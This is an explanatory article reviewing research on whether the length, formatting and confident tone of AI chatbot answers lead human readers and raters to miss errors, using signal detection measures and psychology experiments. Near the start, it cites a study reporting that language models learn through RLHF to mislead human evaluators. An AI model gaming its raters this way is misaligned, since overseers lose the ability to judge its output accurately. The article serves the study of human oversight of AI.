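# How answer length, formatting and tone affect human detection of AI errors

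## What does it mean for presentation to hide an error, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to almost any question, and some of those answers are wrong. Users have to catch the errors before they act on an answer. Workers also have to catch them when they judge answers, because developers use those judgements to compare and train the models. Researchers study whether the length, formatting and tone of an answer change how many of its errors these people catch.

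Asked which planet has the shortest day, an AI might answer tersely, "Saturn, about 10.5 hours." A more polished answer might be "**Saturn has the shortest day of any planet in the solar system.** It completes a full rotation on its axis in roughly ten and a half hours." Both answers make the same claims, and both are wrong. They give Saturn's rotation time correctly, but Jupiter rotates in just under ten hours.

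*Presentation* is everything about an answer except what it claims: its length, formatting, fluency, vocabulary and tone. Polish hides the error about Saturn if it leads a reader to accept an answer that the same reader would have rejected in the terse version. Nobody can watch that happen in a single person, since a reader who has judged one version no longer comes fresh to the other. Experimenters therefore spread the versions across different readers and compare *false acceptance rates*, the share of wrong answers that readers judge to be right. (Some papers call this the false positive rate. One minus it is the *error detection rate*.)

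Such judgements also shape the models themselves. A *rater* is a person, usually paid, who judges AI answers so that a developer can evaluate or train a model. Raters often see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Records of such choices, whether made by raters or the public, are called *preference data*. Developers train a *reward model* on preference data to predict which answers people will prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the reward model inherits the weaknesses of the people whose judgements it was trained on.

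### Trust, reliance, preference and detection

Studies of presentation measure four things, which many readers of the literature treat as one. Of the four, only detection shows directly that somebody missed an error.

A rating of trust or credibility is the easiest measure to collect. But trust is an attitude, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it does not always match behaviour, because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of made-up facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI answers, and said they had little trust in them, but still relied on them heavily. A higher credibility score for polished answers also doesn't show which answers readers trusted more. If they trusted only the correct ones more,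 the polish did no harm.

*Overreliance* means acting on or agreeing with an AI answer that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues review several ways to measure it. The simplest is to count how often a person's final answer agrees with the AI's, but this includes people who already held the same false belief. Other researchers record people's answers before showing them the AI's, then count how often they switch to it or, for numerical estimates, measure how far they move towards it. A switch is still ambiguous, because someone in a hurry may act on an answer while half suspecting that it is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that outcome measures of this kind cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

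People's preference between two answers doesn't reliably show whether they noticed an error. A voter can see the mistake in an answer and choose it anyway because the alternative is worse or barely responds to the question. If both answers contain the same mistake, the vote doesn't show whether the voter noticed it. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. They could have overlooked the errors, or noticed them and minded the other flaws more. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, in pairwise comparisons of answers to clinical cases, the winners were systematically longer and preference ran against ratings on safety-critical criteria. This is good evidence that preference is a poor stand-in for safety, but it doesn't measure how many errors people missed. Some voters may not have read the answers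 they voted on, a possibility that *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, raises about its own data.

To measure detection, a researcher asks readers whether an answer is right and compares their verdicts with a reliable answer key. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. They reported separately how often the model was right, how often evaluators approved its output, and how often they approved output that was wrong. Otherwise, a rise in approval could just mean that the answers had improved. The results also depend on how approval is defined. Evaluators gave their confidence in five steps from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted only confidence above 50% as approval, so an evaluator who was exactly undecided about a wrong answer was counted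 as rejecting it.

### Sensitivity and leniency

A reader may have a high false acceptance rate because they are bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they are ready to accept most answers. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* draws this distinction for news and other public claims, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who check AI output. Both papers use signal detection theory, a general account of how an observer separates a signal from noise.

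The theory assumes that every answer leaves the reader with some impression of correctness, which varies along a scale. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The reader accepts whatever falls above a cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them, and it measures *leniency*: the lower c is, the more lenient the reader. Both come from two observed rates:

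d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(false acceptance rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. (At exactly 0% or 100% it is infinite, and researchers with small samples have to nudge such rates inwards before using the formulas.)

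Suppose that readers of terse answers accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. After an editor polishes every answer, they accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The false acceptance rate has risen by half, mostly because readers have become more lenient towards all answers, right or wrong. Sensitivity, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, falls only from 1.09 to 1.03, while c falls from −0.29 to −0.77.

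Suppose instead that polish makes readers accept more of the wrong answers, while they still accept 80% of the right ones. The false acceptance rate is the same 60%, but sensitivity falls to 0.59, just over half of what it was.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if a tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% | 78% |
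| Polished, all answers gain | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% | 85% |
| Polished, only wrong answers gain | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 60% | 76% |

A study that shows people only wrong answers measures only the false acceptance rate, which isn't enough to determine whether polish made readers more lenient or less able to tell good answers from bad. The difference matters because a warning that makes readers stricter may undo the leniency but will not restore that ability.

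"Leniency" describes the rates and does not imply that readers have decided to relax their standards. The formulas give the same result whether readers lower their cut-off or keep it fixed while polish makes every answer seem a little more correct. Distinguishing these cases requires other evidence about why readers respond to fluent writing as they do.

The sign of c also depends on what counts as a hit. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count accepting correct advice as a hit, as the formulas here do, so a negative c means that a person tends to accept advice. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, count catching an error as a hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged.

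### The share of wrong answers

Whether greater leniency makes readers less accurate depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If half are wrong, the share of correct verdicts in the worked example falls from 70% to 65%. If a tenth are wrong, it rises from 78% to 85%, because readers now accept many right answers that they used to reject. If a third are wrong, it stays the same.

Polished presentation can let more errors through even when it raises readers' overall accuracy. Among 1,000 answers of which 100 are wrong, readers of the terse versions accept 40 wrong answers and reject 180 right ones, while readers of the polished versions accept 60 and reject 90. Polish therefore adds 20 missed errors and prevents 90 needless rejections. The terse answers are better if a missed error is more than four and a half times as bad as a needless rejection, as it clearly is when the error is a wrong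 drug dose.

When errors are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well people check answers. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, a person who accepted them all unread would score 90%, higher than either group. Peh and colleagues therefore make the best criterion depend on the share of errors and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Greater leniency can improve the judgement of people who start out too strict. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to the detection of fake videos, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When its advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted it in only 34% of the cases where it was correct and in about 20% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which is poor discernment, and a c of roughly +0.6, which is a strong reluctance to accept the advice. Most of these systems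 gave a label or a probability rather than prose, so the figures are weak evidence about polished writing, but they do show that we can't assume readers start from a sensible cut-off.

Experimenters often make errors far more common than in ordinary use, because a study with few wrong answers provides little data on how people treat them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) chose multiple-choice questions that their two models answered correctly only 55% and 50% of the time. This design is sound for estimating false acceptance rates and sensitivity. But a presentation that lowers people's overall accuracy in such a study may raise it where the AI is usually right.

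### Why votes and chat logs mislead

Chat logs rarely record what a researcher needs to measure the effect of presentation, even though millions of real conversations and votes exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. Where the answer made a checkable claim and the user engaged with it, users visibly questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. The study counts the rest as "accepting", but some of those users may have checked elsewhere before carrying on, and some who disputed an answer may have been wrong to. The study also did not assess which answers were correct, so its data cannot be used to calculate a false acceptance rate.

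Votes have a different problem because presentation and quality are correlated. A longer answer may contain more claims, and more useful ones, and a stronger model may also format its answers more clearly. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case. In its original comparisons, the output built to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. People chose that output in 66.9% of comparisons, but it is almost impossible to tell from those choices alone whether they were responding to quality or length.

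Statisticians can adjust for some of this with *style control*, which estimates model rankings after allowing for differences in length and formatting. Arena, which runs the public voting site Chatbot Arena, describes its own version as observational and says it could go wrong. For example, step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Arena gives the same caution about its adjustment for positive tone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes from the French site, explains that the adjustment removes a bias if presentation sways voters independently of content, but removes information about quality if clear structure is part of a better answer. The votes are not enough to determine which of these is happening.

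### What a content-fixed experiment adds

A *content-fixed experiment* separates the effect of presentation from the effect of quality. The researcher changes the presentation, keeps the claims the same, and randomly assigns readers to a version. If readers accept the polished version of the claim about Saturn more often than the terse one, differences in content cannot be the reason. To measure hidden errors, the experiment also needs a reliable answer key, each reader's judgment of whether the answer is right, and a mix of right and wrong answers.

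Few studies have all of this. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) presented the same responses as text and as audio, which keeps the words identical, but collected ratings of quality rather than verdicts on correctness. Steyvers and colleagues collected something closer to a verdict by asking participants to estimate the probability that the model's answer was right. They kept the answer constant and varied the length and stated confidence of the explanation. Each question appeared in every style across participants, but nobody saw it twice. Longer explanations raised the estimates but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a random right answer received a higher estimate than a random wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, where 0.5 is guessing. This resembles the leniency pattern in the worked example.

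Yet a long explanation gives reasons that a short one leaves out, and those reasons are claims too. Only the answer stayed fixed, so length and content still varied together to some degree. *JudgmentBench* had the same problem when it had outputs regenerated to reverse the difference in length, since rewriting to a word count can also change the substance. Tone is hard to separate from content for a different reason. "I am sure" and "I am not sure" don't change the claim about Saturn, but they do change how strongly the reader is told to believe it.

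Holding the content constant also removes information that readers may reasonably use. Outside the laboratory, polished answers may be right more often than clumsy ones, and readers who rely on polish would then do better than those who ignore it. An experiment that polishes right and wrong answers alike can measure how much presentation changes readers' verdicts when it carries no information about accuracy. The number of errors that presentation causes people to miss in ordinary use depends on how closely polish tracks accuracy in the answers they receive. Estimating that requires checking a sample of those answers for correctness.

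## Why do readers take fluent and confident writing as a sign of accuracy?

Psychologists began studying why people believe well-presented claims decades before chatbots existed, and they have offered four main explanations. Readers may mistake ease of reading for truth, take a longer argument to be a stronger one, assume that a confident speaker knows more, or let one good impression influence their other judgements. All four could apply to the same reader, but they imply different things about which features of an AI answer would hide its errors.

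### Ease of reading

*Processing fluency* is how easy information feels to take in. It depends partly on things that have no bearing on whether a statement is true, such as the contrast between text and background, the readability of a font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, *Metacognitive Experiences as Information*, 2021).

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, found that students judged more statements true when the text was easier to see. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some of them false, on a white screen. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out clearly, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with an average of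 about 0.49 for repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, attribute the effect of fluency to familiarity. People know that familiar material is easier to process, so when a text is easy to read, they infer that they have seen the claim before and that many other people probably believe it.

Song and Schwarz also tested whether readers miss more errors when text is easy to read. They asked 32 students, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Song and Schwarz warned the students that some questions might be ill-formed and told them to write "can't say" for those. Fifteen of the 17 students (88%) who read the question in a clear black font answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 (53%) who read it in a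 grey script font.

Hard-to-read print also made the same students worse at answering a question with no error in it. The share who correctly named Switzerland as the country famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives fell by the same amount, from 88% to 53%. Song and Schwarz then gave 60 other students a question that put Joshua, rather than Jonah, inside the whale. Hard-to-read print cut the share who missed the error from 47% to 23%. Correct answers to the Switzerland question fell from 63% to 50%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

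Hard-to-read print seems to have made students doubt the first answer that came to mind, whether it was right or wrong. If AI answers work the same way, clear writing mainly makes readers more lenient, so they miss more errors but also reject fewer right answers. The comparison with AI answers is imperfect, because no student in the first experiment called the Switzerland question ill-formed. Those who lost confidence in the right answer named another country or said they didn't know.

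Song and Schwarz suggested that hard-to-read print alerts people to a possible problem and makes them think more analytically. They cited research in which people reasoned better when the material was harder to process. In the best-known experiment of this kind, 40 people tackled maths problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The participants solved more of these problems when the font was hard to read.

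Later experiments did not support that result. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts and found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts. The more than 7,000 participants averaged 1.43 out of 3 in the easy font and 1.42 in the hard one, according to The Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but Meyer and colleagues found little evidence that they made people reason more carefully. *Disfluent Fonts Do Not Help People to Solve Math and Non-Math Problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit for other kinds of problem either, regardless of how good people were with numbers.

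These experiments give little reason to expect that making AI answers harder to read would make people better at checking them. The failed replications don't refute Reber and Schwarz, who measured belief rather than reasoning, but they do make the Moses result look fragile. That experiment is the closest of these to error detection, but it used 92 students and two trick questions.

If fluency matters, difficult vocabulary should make a text less impressive. Yet most undergraduates admit to using complex words to seem intelligent, according to Quillette's *Stupid Is as Stupid Writes* (2018). The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer tested this tactic in five experiments, published in a 2006 paper. In one, described in Business Insider's *Using Big Words to Sound Sophisticated Makes You Seem Less Intelligent*, he replaced every word of nine or more letters in a sociology dissertation abstract with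 a shorter one from a thesaurus. The 35 Stanford students who took part rated the author of the simplified version as more intelligent.

Oppenheimer's result suggests that trying to sound sophisticated does not always impress readers. But his students judged the author's intelligence, not the text's accuracy, and needlessly long words are different from technical terms that the subject requires.

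### The number and length of arguments

People don't always make the effort to evaluate an argument. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished *systematic* processing, in which people work through the arguments, from *heuristic* processing, in which they rely on simple rules such as "experts are usually right". She expected people to use such rules when little depends on their being right.

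Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1984 that the number of arguments can serve as one of these rules. In their experiment, described in *"Top 10" Reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014), students read a case for introducing comprehensive exams at their university, with either three strong arguments or nine specious ones. Students who thought the exams might start the next year found the three strong arguments more persuasive, while those who thought the change was ten years away were more persuaded by the nine specious ones.

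Chaiken's own results on the number of arguments were the opposite. In her first experiment, 183 undergraduates read either two or six arguments from an administrator for sleeping less or for changing the university calendar. Students who expected to discuss the topic at a later session found six arguments more persuasive than two. The number made no significant difference to the others, who responded instead to whether the administrator had praised or insulted undergraduates. The results probably differ from Petty and Cacioppo's because Chaiken drew all the arguments from one pool of reasonable points, so her longer case gave attentive readers more real evidence, while Petty and Cacioppo's gave them only more bad arguments.

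Chaiken's first experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of arguments had a significant effect in one group and not in the other, but the difference between the groups was not itself significant. A second experiment, with 80 students, did find a significant difference between groups. Students who thought that a change to the calendar was years away moved 4.7 points on a 15-point scale after one argument from a likable speaker, and 2.2 points after five arguments from an unlikable one. Students who expected the change sooner tended the other way, moving 2.8 and 3.7 points respectively.

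An AI answer can also be long without containing more arguments. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came close to testing the effect of length with content held fixed. They gave 120 students an interview with a man who opposed environmental preservation. Every version made three arguments, but the long versions used about twice as many words. A week or two earlier, the students had listed what they knew about preservation and what they had done about it.

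Among the 39 students who had listed least, those who read a long version ended up closer to the speaker's opinion than those who read a shorter one, by 1.3 points on a 15-point scale when the arguments were strong and 1.7 when they were weak. Length had no detectable effect on the other students, although the difference between the two groups again fell short of significance. Across all the students, the long versions also made the speaker seem more expert on average, but those who had listed least rated his expertise about the same either way. Length did not make his arguments seem more valid.

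Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn a rule that length implies strength, because the strong cases they have met were usually the longer ones. If so, long AI answers would be most misleading on subjects that the reader knows little about, which are often the subjects people ask about. (Long answers may also hide errors simply because they take longer to check, which requires no such rule.)

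Other experiments found that giving more arguments didn't help, or even backfired. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three, and made some students care about the issue by letting them vote on their own final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant overall effect. Weaver and colleagues cut a US health agency's list of ten reasons to quit smoking to the two strongest. The 34 smokers in their study were more inclined to quit after reading the short list (5.4 on a seven-point scale) than the full one (3.9). The researchers think that readers average the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up, so weak reasons dilute strong ones. In a similar study of reasons to exercise, the short list worked better only among people who enjoy thinking hard. Padding an AI answer could therefore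 make careful readers more suspicious of it.

### Confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, ran three experiments on the *confidence heuristic*, the tendency to assume that a more confident speaker knows more. College students compared two fictional financial advisors, who each judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning stocks given a 70% chance of rising did rise about 70% of the time. The other made more extreme judgements than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. In the last two, an advisor's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the advisor was.

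This explanation is the most relevant to tone. If it is right, readers will miss more wrong answers when a chatbot states them flatly than when it hedges. A calibrated speaker's confidence is good information, but it is a mistake to trust a speaker's confidence without knowing whether they are calibrated.

*When Less Confident Forecasts Signal More Expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, in domains that included financial advice and sports results. Advisors could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, as long as they varied it more from one prediction to the next. But reflective thinkers stopped favouring moderately confident advisors when the outcome seemed highly predictable. Many questions people ask chatbots have settled answers, so even reflective readers may take a hedged answer to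 them as a sign of ignorance.

### First impressions

A *halo effect* occurs when a good impression of one quality raises people's ratings of unrelated ones. In Chaiken's first experiment, the likable and unlikable administrators differed only in whether they praised or insulted undergraduates, yet students rated the likable one as more expert, trustworthy and unbiased, as well as warmer. By analogy, people would rate a friendly or neatly laid out AI answer as more accurate.

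The halo effect has limits. In Chaiken's second experiment, the likable speaker praised the students' university and city over his previous ones, then gave a single argument. Students found him warmer and friendlier than the unlikable speaker but less sincere, perhaps because they recognised flattery. The evidence for a halo effect here is also weaker than the evidence for the other explanations, because Chaiken did not set out to study it and her students were judging a person, not checking a text for errors.

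### Why these shortcuts used to work

Relying on polish can be sensible when the writer is human. A clear, detailed and well-organised explanation takes less effort from someone who understands the subject than from someone who is bluffing, so polish is some evidence of knowledge. Economists call this a costly signal. Chaiken points out that simple rules save readers effort but sometimes lead them to accept wrong claims or reject correct ones.

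A language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Suppose that 70% of the answers people write are right, and that they polish 60% of their right answers but only 20% of their wrong ones. A polished answer then has an 87.5% chance of being right, so readers have good reason to trust it more than a clumsy one. If a model is also right 70% of the time but polishes everything, its polished answers have only a 70% chance of being right. A reader who trusts them as much as polished answers written by people expects one error in eight answers but gets almost one in three.

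A model may be more accurate than most human writers, in which case its track record would justify trusting it more. Its polish would still not help readers work out which of its answers were wrong. It is also uncertain how much readers lose when polish stops being a sign of accuracy, since none of the experiments described here measured how well polish indicates knowledge among human writers.

People can unlearn the habit of treating fluency as a sign of accuracy, at least in a laboratory. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants to associate high fluency with falseness, and participants learned this more easily when the fluency came from colour contrast than when it came from repetition. Chatbot users have a harder task because they seldom find out systematically which answers were wrong, and because polish has become uninformative for them rather than a sign of error.

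The table sets out what each explanation implies about the false acceptance rate for AI answers.

| Explanation | Length | Formatting | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | No rise from length itself; a fall if padding makes the text harder to read | A rise with clear layout | A rise with plain wording, whether confident or hedged |
| Argument quantity | A rise, mainly among readers who know or care little about the subject | A rise if a list makes the reasons look more numerous | No effect |
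| Confidence heuristic | No effect | No effect | A rise with sure wording and a fall with hedges, perhaps reversed for reflective readers on uncertain questions |
| Halo effect | A rise if length impresses the reader | A rise with attractive layout, even if it makes the text no easier to read | A rise with friendliness, unless it looks like flattery |

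## Do longer answers hide errors?

Suppose a reader needs 30 seconds to check each claim in an answer and has three minutes, the time Wen and colleagues allowed for questions about a long passage. The reader can check six claims. If the answer makes six claims and one is wrong, the reader will reach the error. If it makes eighteen and one is wrong, checking them all would take nine minutes, and a reader who picks six at random has a one-in-three chance of reaching the error.

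A longer answer may contain more errors, which makes it easier to find at least one. If three of an answer's eighteen claims are wrong, a reader who checks six at random has a 73% chance of finding at least one error. On average they find one of the three, and they find all three only about once in 40 attempts. Finding one is enough for a reader who throws out any answer with a mistake in it, but a reader who corrects the mistakes they find and uses the rest will keep two wrong claims on average.

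These figures assume that readers pick claims to check at random, which real readers don't do. Readers will do better than the figures if they check the most doubtful-looking claims first, provided that wrong claims look more doubtful than right ones. They will do worse if they start at the top and run out of time, and most of the errors are near the end. Length could also mislead readers with unlimited time if they think a longer argument is a stronger one.

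### Do longer answers contain more errors?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each response into individual claims and searched for support on Wikipedia, then on Google. *Factual precision*, the share of claims with support, fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

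Longer answers also contain more facts, so even a small drop can mean many more errors. If facts grow in proportion to words, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many unsupported facts as a 100-word one. In one of the experiments, biographies averaged about 60 facts after the first sentence, and 9% of them lacked support. Checking all 60 at 30 seconds each would take half an hour. A reader who checked six at random would find an error a little less than half the time, and would miss about five errors.

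Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. Their results supported the explanation that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. When it wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life, precision was two to three points lower than when it split the same number of words between two parts. They also tested whether early errors cause later ones, but putting a mistake in the first sentence barely changed the precision of the remaining sentences (91.2%, against 90.8% without the mistake). Nor did the model become less accurate as its own text accumulated. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92% precise whether it followed 100 words of other material or 400.

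If that is right, most of the extra errors are in the obscure details that a model adds to fill space. The first sentence of a biography was 97% precise, compared with 91% for the rest. A reader who starts at the top therefore reads the most reliable material first.

Some of the decline may come from the checker, which counts a fact as wrong if it finds no support online. Obscure facts are the most likely to lack that support even when they are true. The checker disagreed with human annotators on 11% of a sample of 786 facts, which is higher than the error rate it reported at any length. Zhao and colleagues tested only one model, and they cite an earlier study in which longer descriptions did not contain more false details.

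Programming answers show why length alone is a poor guide to accuracy. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and checked the answers by hand. They found at least one error in 52% of the answers and judged 77% verbose, meaning they contained repetition, irrelevant material or unnecessary background. Answers to the most popular questions were more often verbose than answers to the least popular (84% against 72%), but less often wrong (45% against 58%). Kabir and colleagues think the training data included more about popular topics. This fits the results from the biographies, where answers became less reliable when they went beyond what the model had learned in training. A long answer on a familiar topic can stay within those limits.

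The 52% figure is out of date. In 2023 the free version of ChatGPT ran GPT-3.5, which sometimes wrote loops whose condition could never be true. Models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and coding agents can run a program before delivering it. They also deliver much more work at once, so a person has more to check.

Asking for short answers can itself cause errors. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models with two instructions, one simply to answer the user's question and the other to answer it briefly. Some of the questions came from satirical news and assumed things that had never happened, and correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. The instruction to be brief made 11 of the models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

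A long answer may be a warning sign when nobody asked for a particular length. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models did worse on five of six tasks when their replies were longer than usual for the same instruction. The paper suggests that longer replies contain more assumptions, which cause confusion later in the conversation. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), simple statistics about answer length flagged wrong answers from two small models about as well as complex detection methods did. Readers could in principle also treat length as a reason for doubt.

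### Longer explanations make readers more confident

Readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did the opposite. Each of the 301 participants received 40 questions with a model's answers. Some judged multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, an older Google model, on subjects such as physics and history. Others judged short trivia answers from a version of GPT-4o. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely largely on what the model wrote.

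In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. They found two gaps. One, the *calibration gap*, is that the models' confidence matched their accuracy much more closely than the readers' estimates did. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' estimates missed the true accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high.

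The *discrimination gap* is the difference between how well the model's confidence and readers' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, but readers' confidence was higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who didn't.

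The second experiment tested length by showing another 179 people explanations in three lengths, each worded as if the model were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind had about nine words and gave no reason, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Readers were more confident in answers with a short reason than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. Steyvers and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Values above 10 count as strong evidence, and the factor was over 100 for adding a short reason and 25 for lengthening it. The second comparison is the better test of length because both versions give a reason.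 The extra length did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On that measure, the Bayes factor for a difference between the longest explanations and the nine-word ones was 0.23, which is moderate evidence against a difference.

Lack of checking time is an unlikely cause, because most participants didn't know enough to check the claims, and those who judged trivia answers had instructions not to look anything up. A better explanation is that they took a longer case to be a stronger one, as the students who knew least about environmental preservation seem to have done in Wood and colleagues' experiment. An experiment on academic peer review supports this. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) took ten reviews and padded each one with words that added no content. People found the padded versions more persuasive and informative, as Steyvers and colleagues note. This is a cleaner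 test of length than theirs, since the content really did stay the same, but it measured perceived quality and not missed errors. (Voters' liking for longer answers has the same limitation.)

The model's wording also affected readers' confidence. They trusted "I am sure" most, then "I am somewhat sure", then "I am not sure". To see what would happen if these phrases matched the model's own confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the second experiment using only the responses to explanations whose wording did match, such as those that said "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In this subset, both gaps narrowed.

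That result comes from a simulation, because nobody used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely more on the wording, or to ignore it. Better judgement of the model's answers also didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, which required them to identify the right answer as well as doubt a wrong one. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

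### When readers can look things up

Kabir and colleagues also watched 12 programmers, most of them students, judge answers to eight of the Stack Overflow questions. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and a human one in the same format, without being told which was which. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. The programmers failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time.

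The 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They had about four minutes to read a question, judge two answers and fill in the ratings, which may have left many of them short of time. But when the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven said that ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and insightful and that its solutions seemed comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, though with only 12 participants they could have detected only a strong one.

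This is weak evidence about length. The researchers didn't vary it, and ChatGPT's answers were only about a quarter longer than the human ones in the full sample (266 tokens against 214; a token is a word or part of a word). "Comprehensive" may refer to an answer's coverage as much as its length, and people often misjudge what influenced them. The participants also rated the human answers as more correct and more concise, and preferred them 65% of the time, so ChatGPT's answers didn't mislead them in general.

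### Is a medium length best?

A small experiment suggests that people catch the most errors in answers of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from ChatGPT. One problem was to decide whether an argument about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Eight of the outputs were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the analysis intact and planted an error in the conclusion. They sorted the outputs into three equal bands by word count and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly.

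| Length of output | Wrong outputs caught (95% interval) | Right outputs accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 72% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 81% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 80% | 0.3 |

The last column shows sensitivity, calculated from their estimates. If the figures are accurate, people could not tell right outputs from wrong ones at all when the outputs were short, and did much better when they were of medium length. That would be a difference in sensitivity, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found mainly a difference in leniency.

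The figures may well be inaccurate. The intervals are wide, and those for short and medium outputs overlap. They should probably be even wider, because the statistical model accounts for differences between questions but not between people, each of whom gave 15 judgements.

A more serious problem is that each output had only one length. With seven flawed outputs across three length bands, each band had just over two on average, so differences between bands could reflect the particular questions in them. If a band had two flawed outputs, and 30% of people caught the error in one and 78% in the other, the average would be 54%, the same as for the medium band, even if length had no effect. A single output whose conclusion obviously contradicted its analysis could have produced most of the result. The statistical model adjusts for question difficulty, but that can't solve the problem with so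 few flawed questions at each length.

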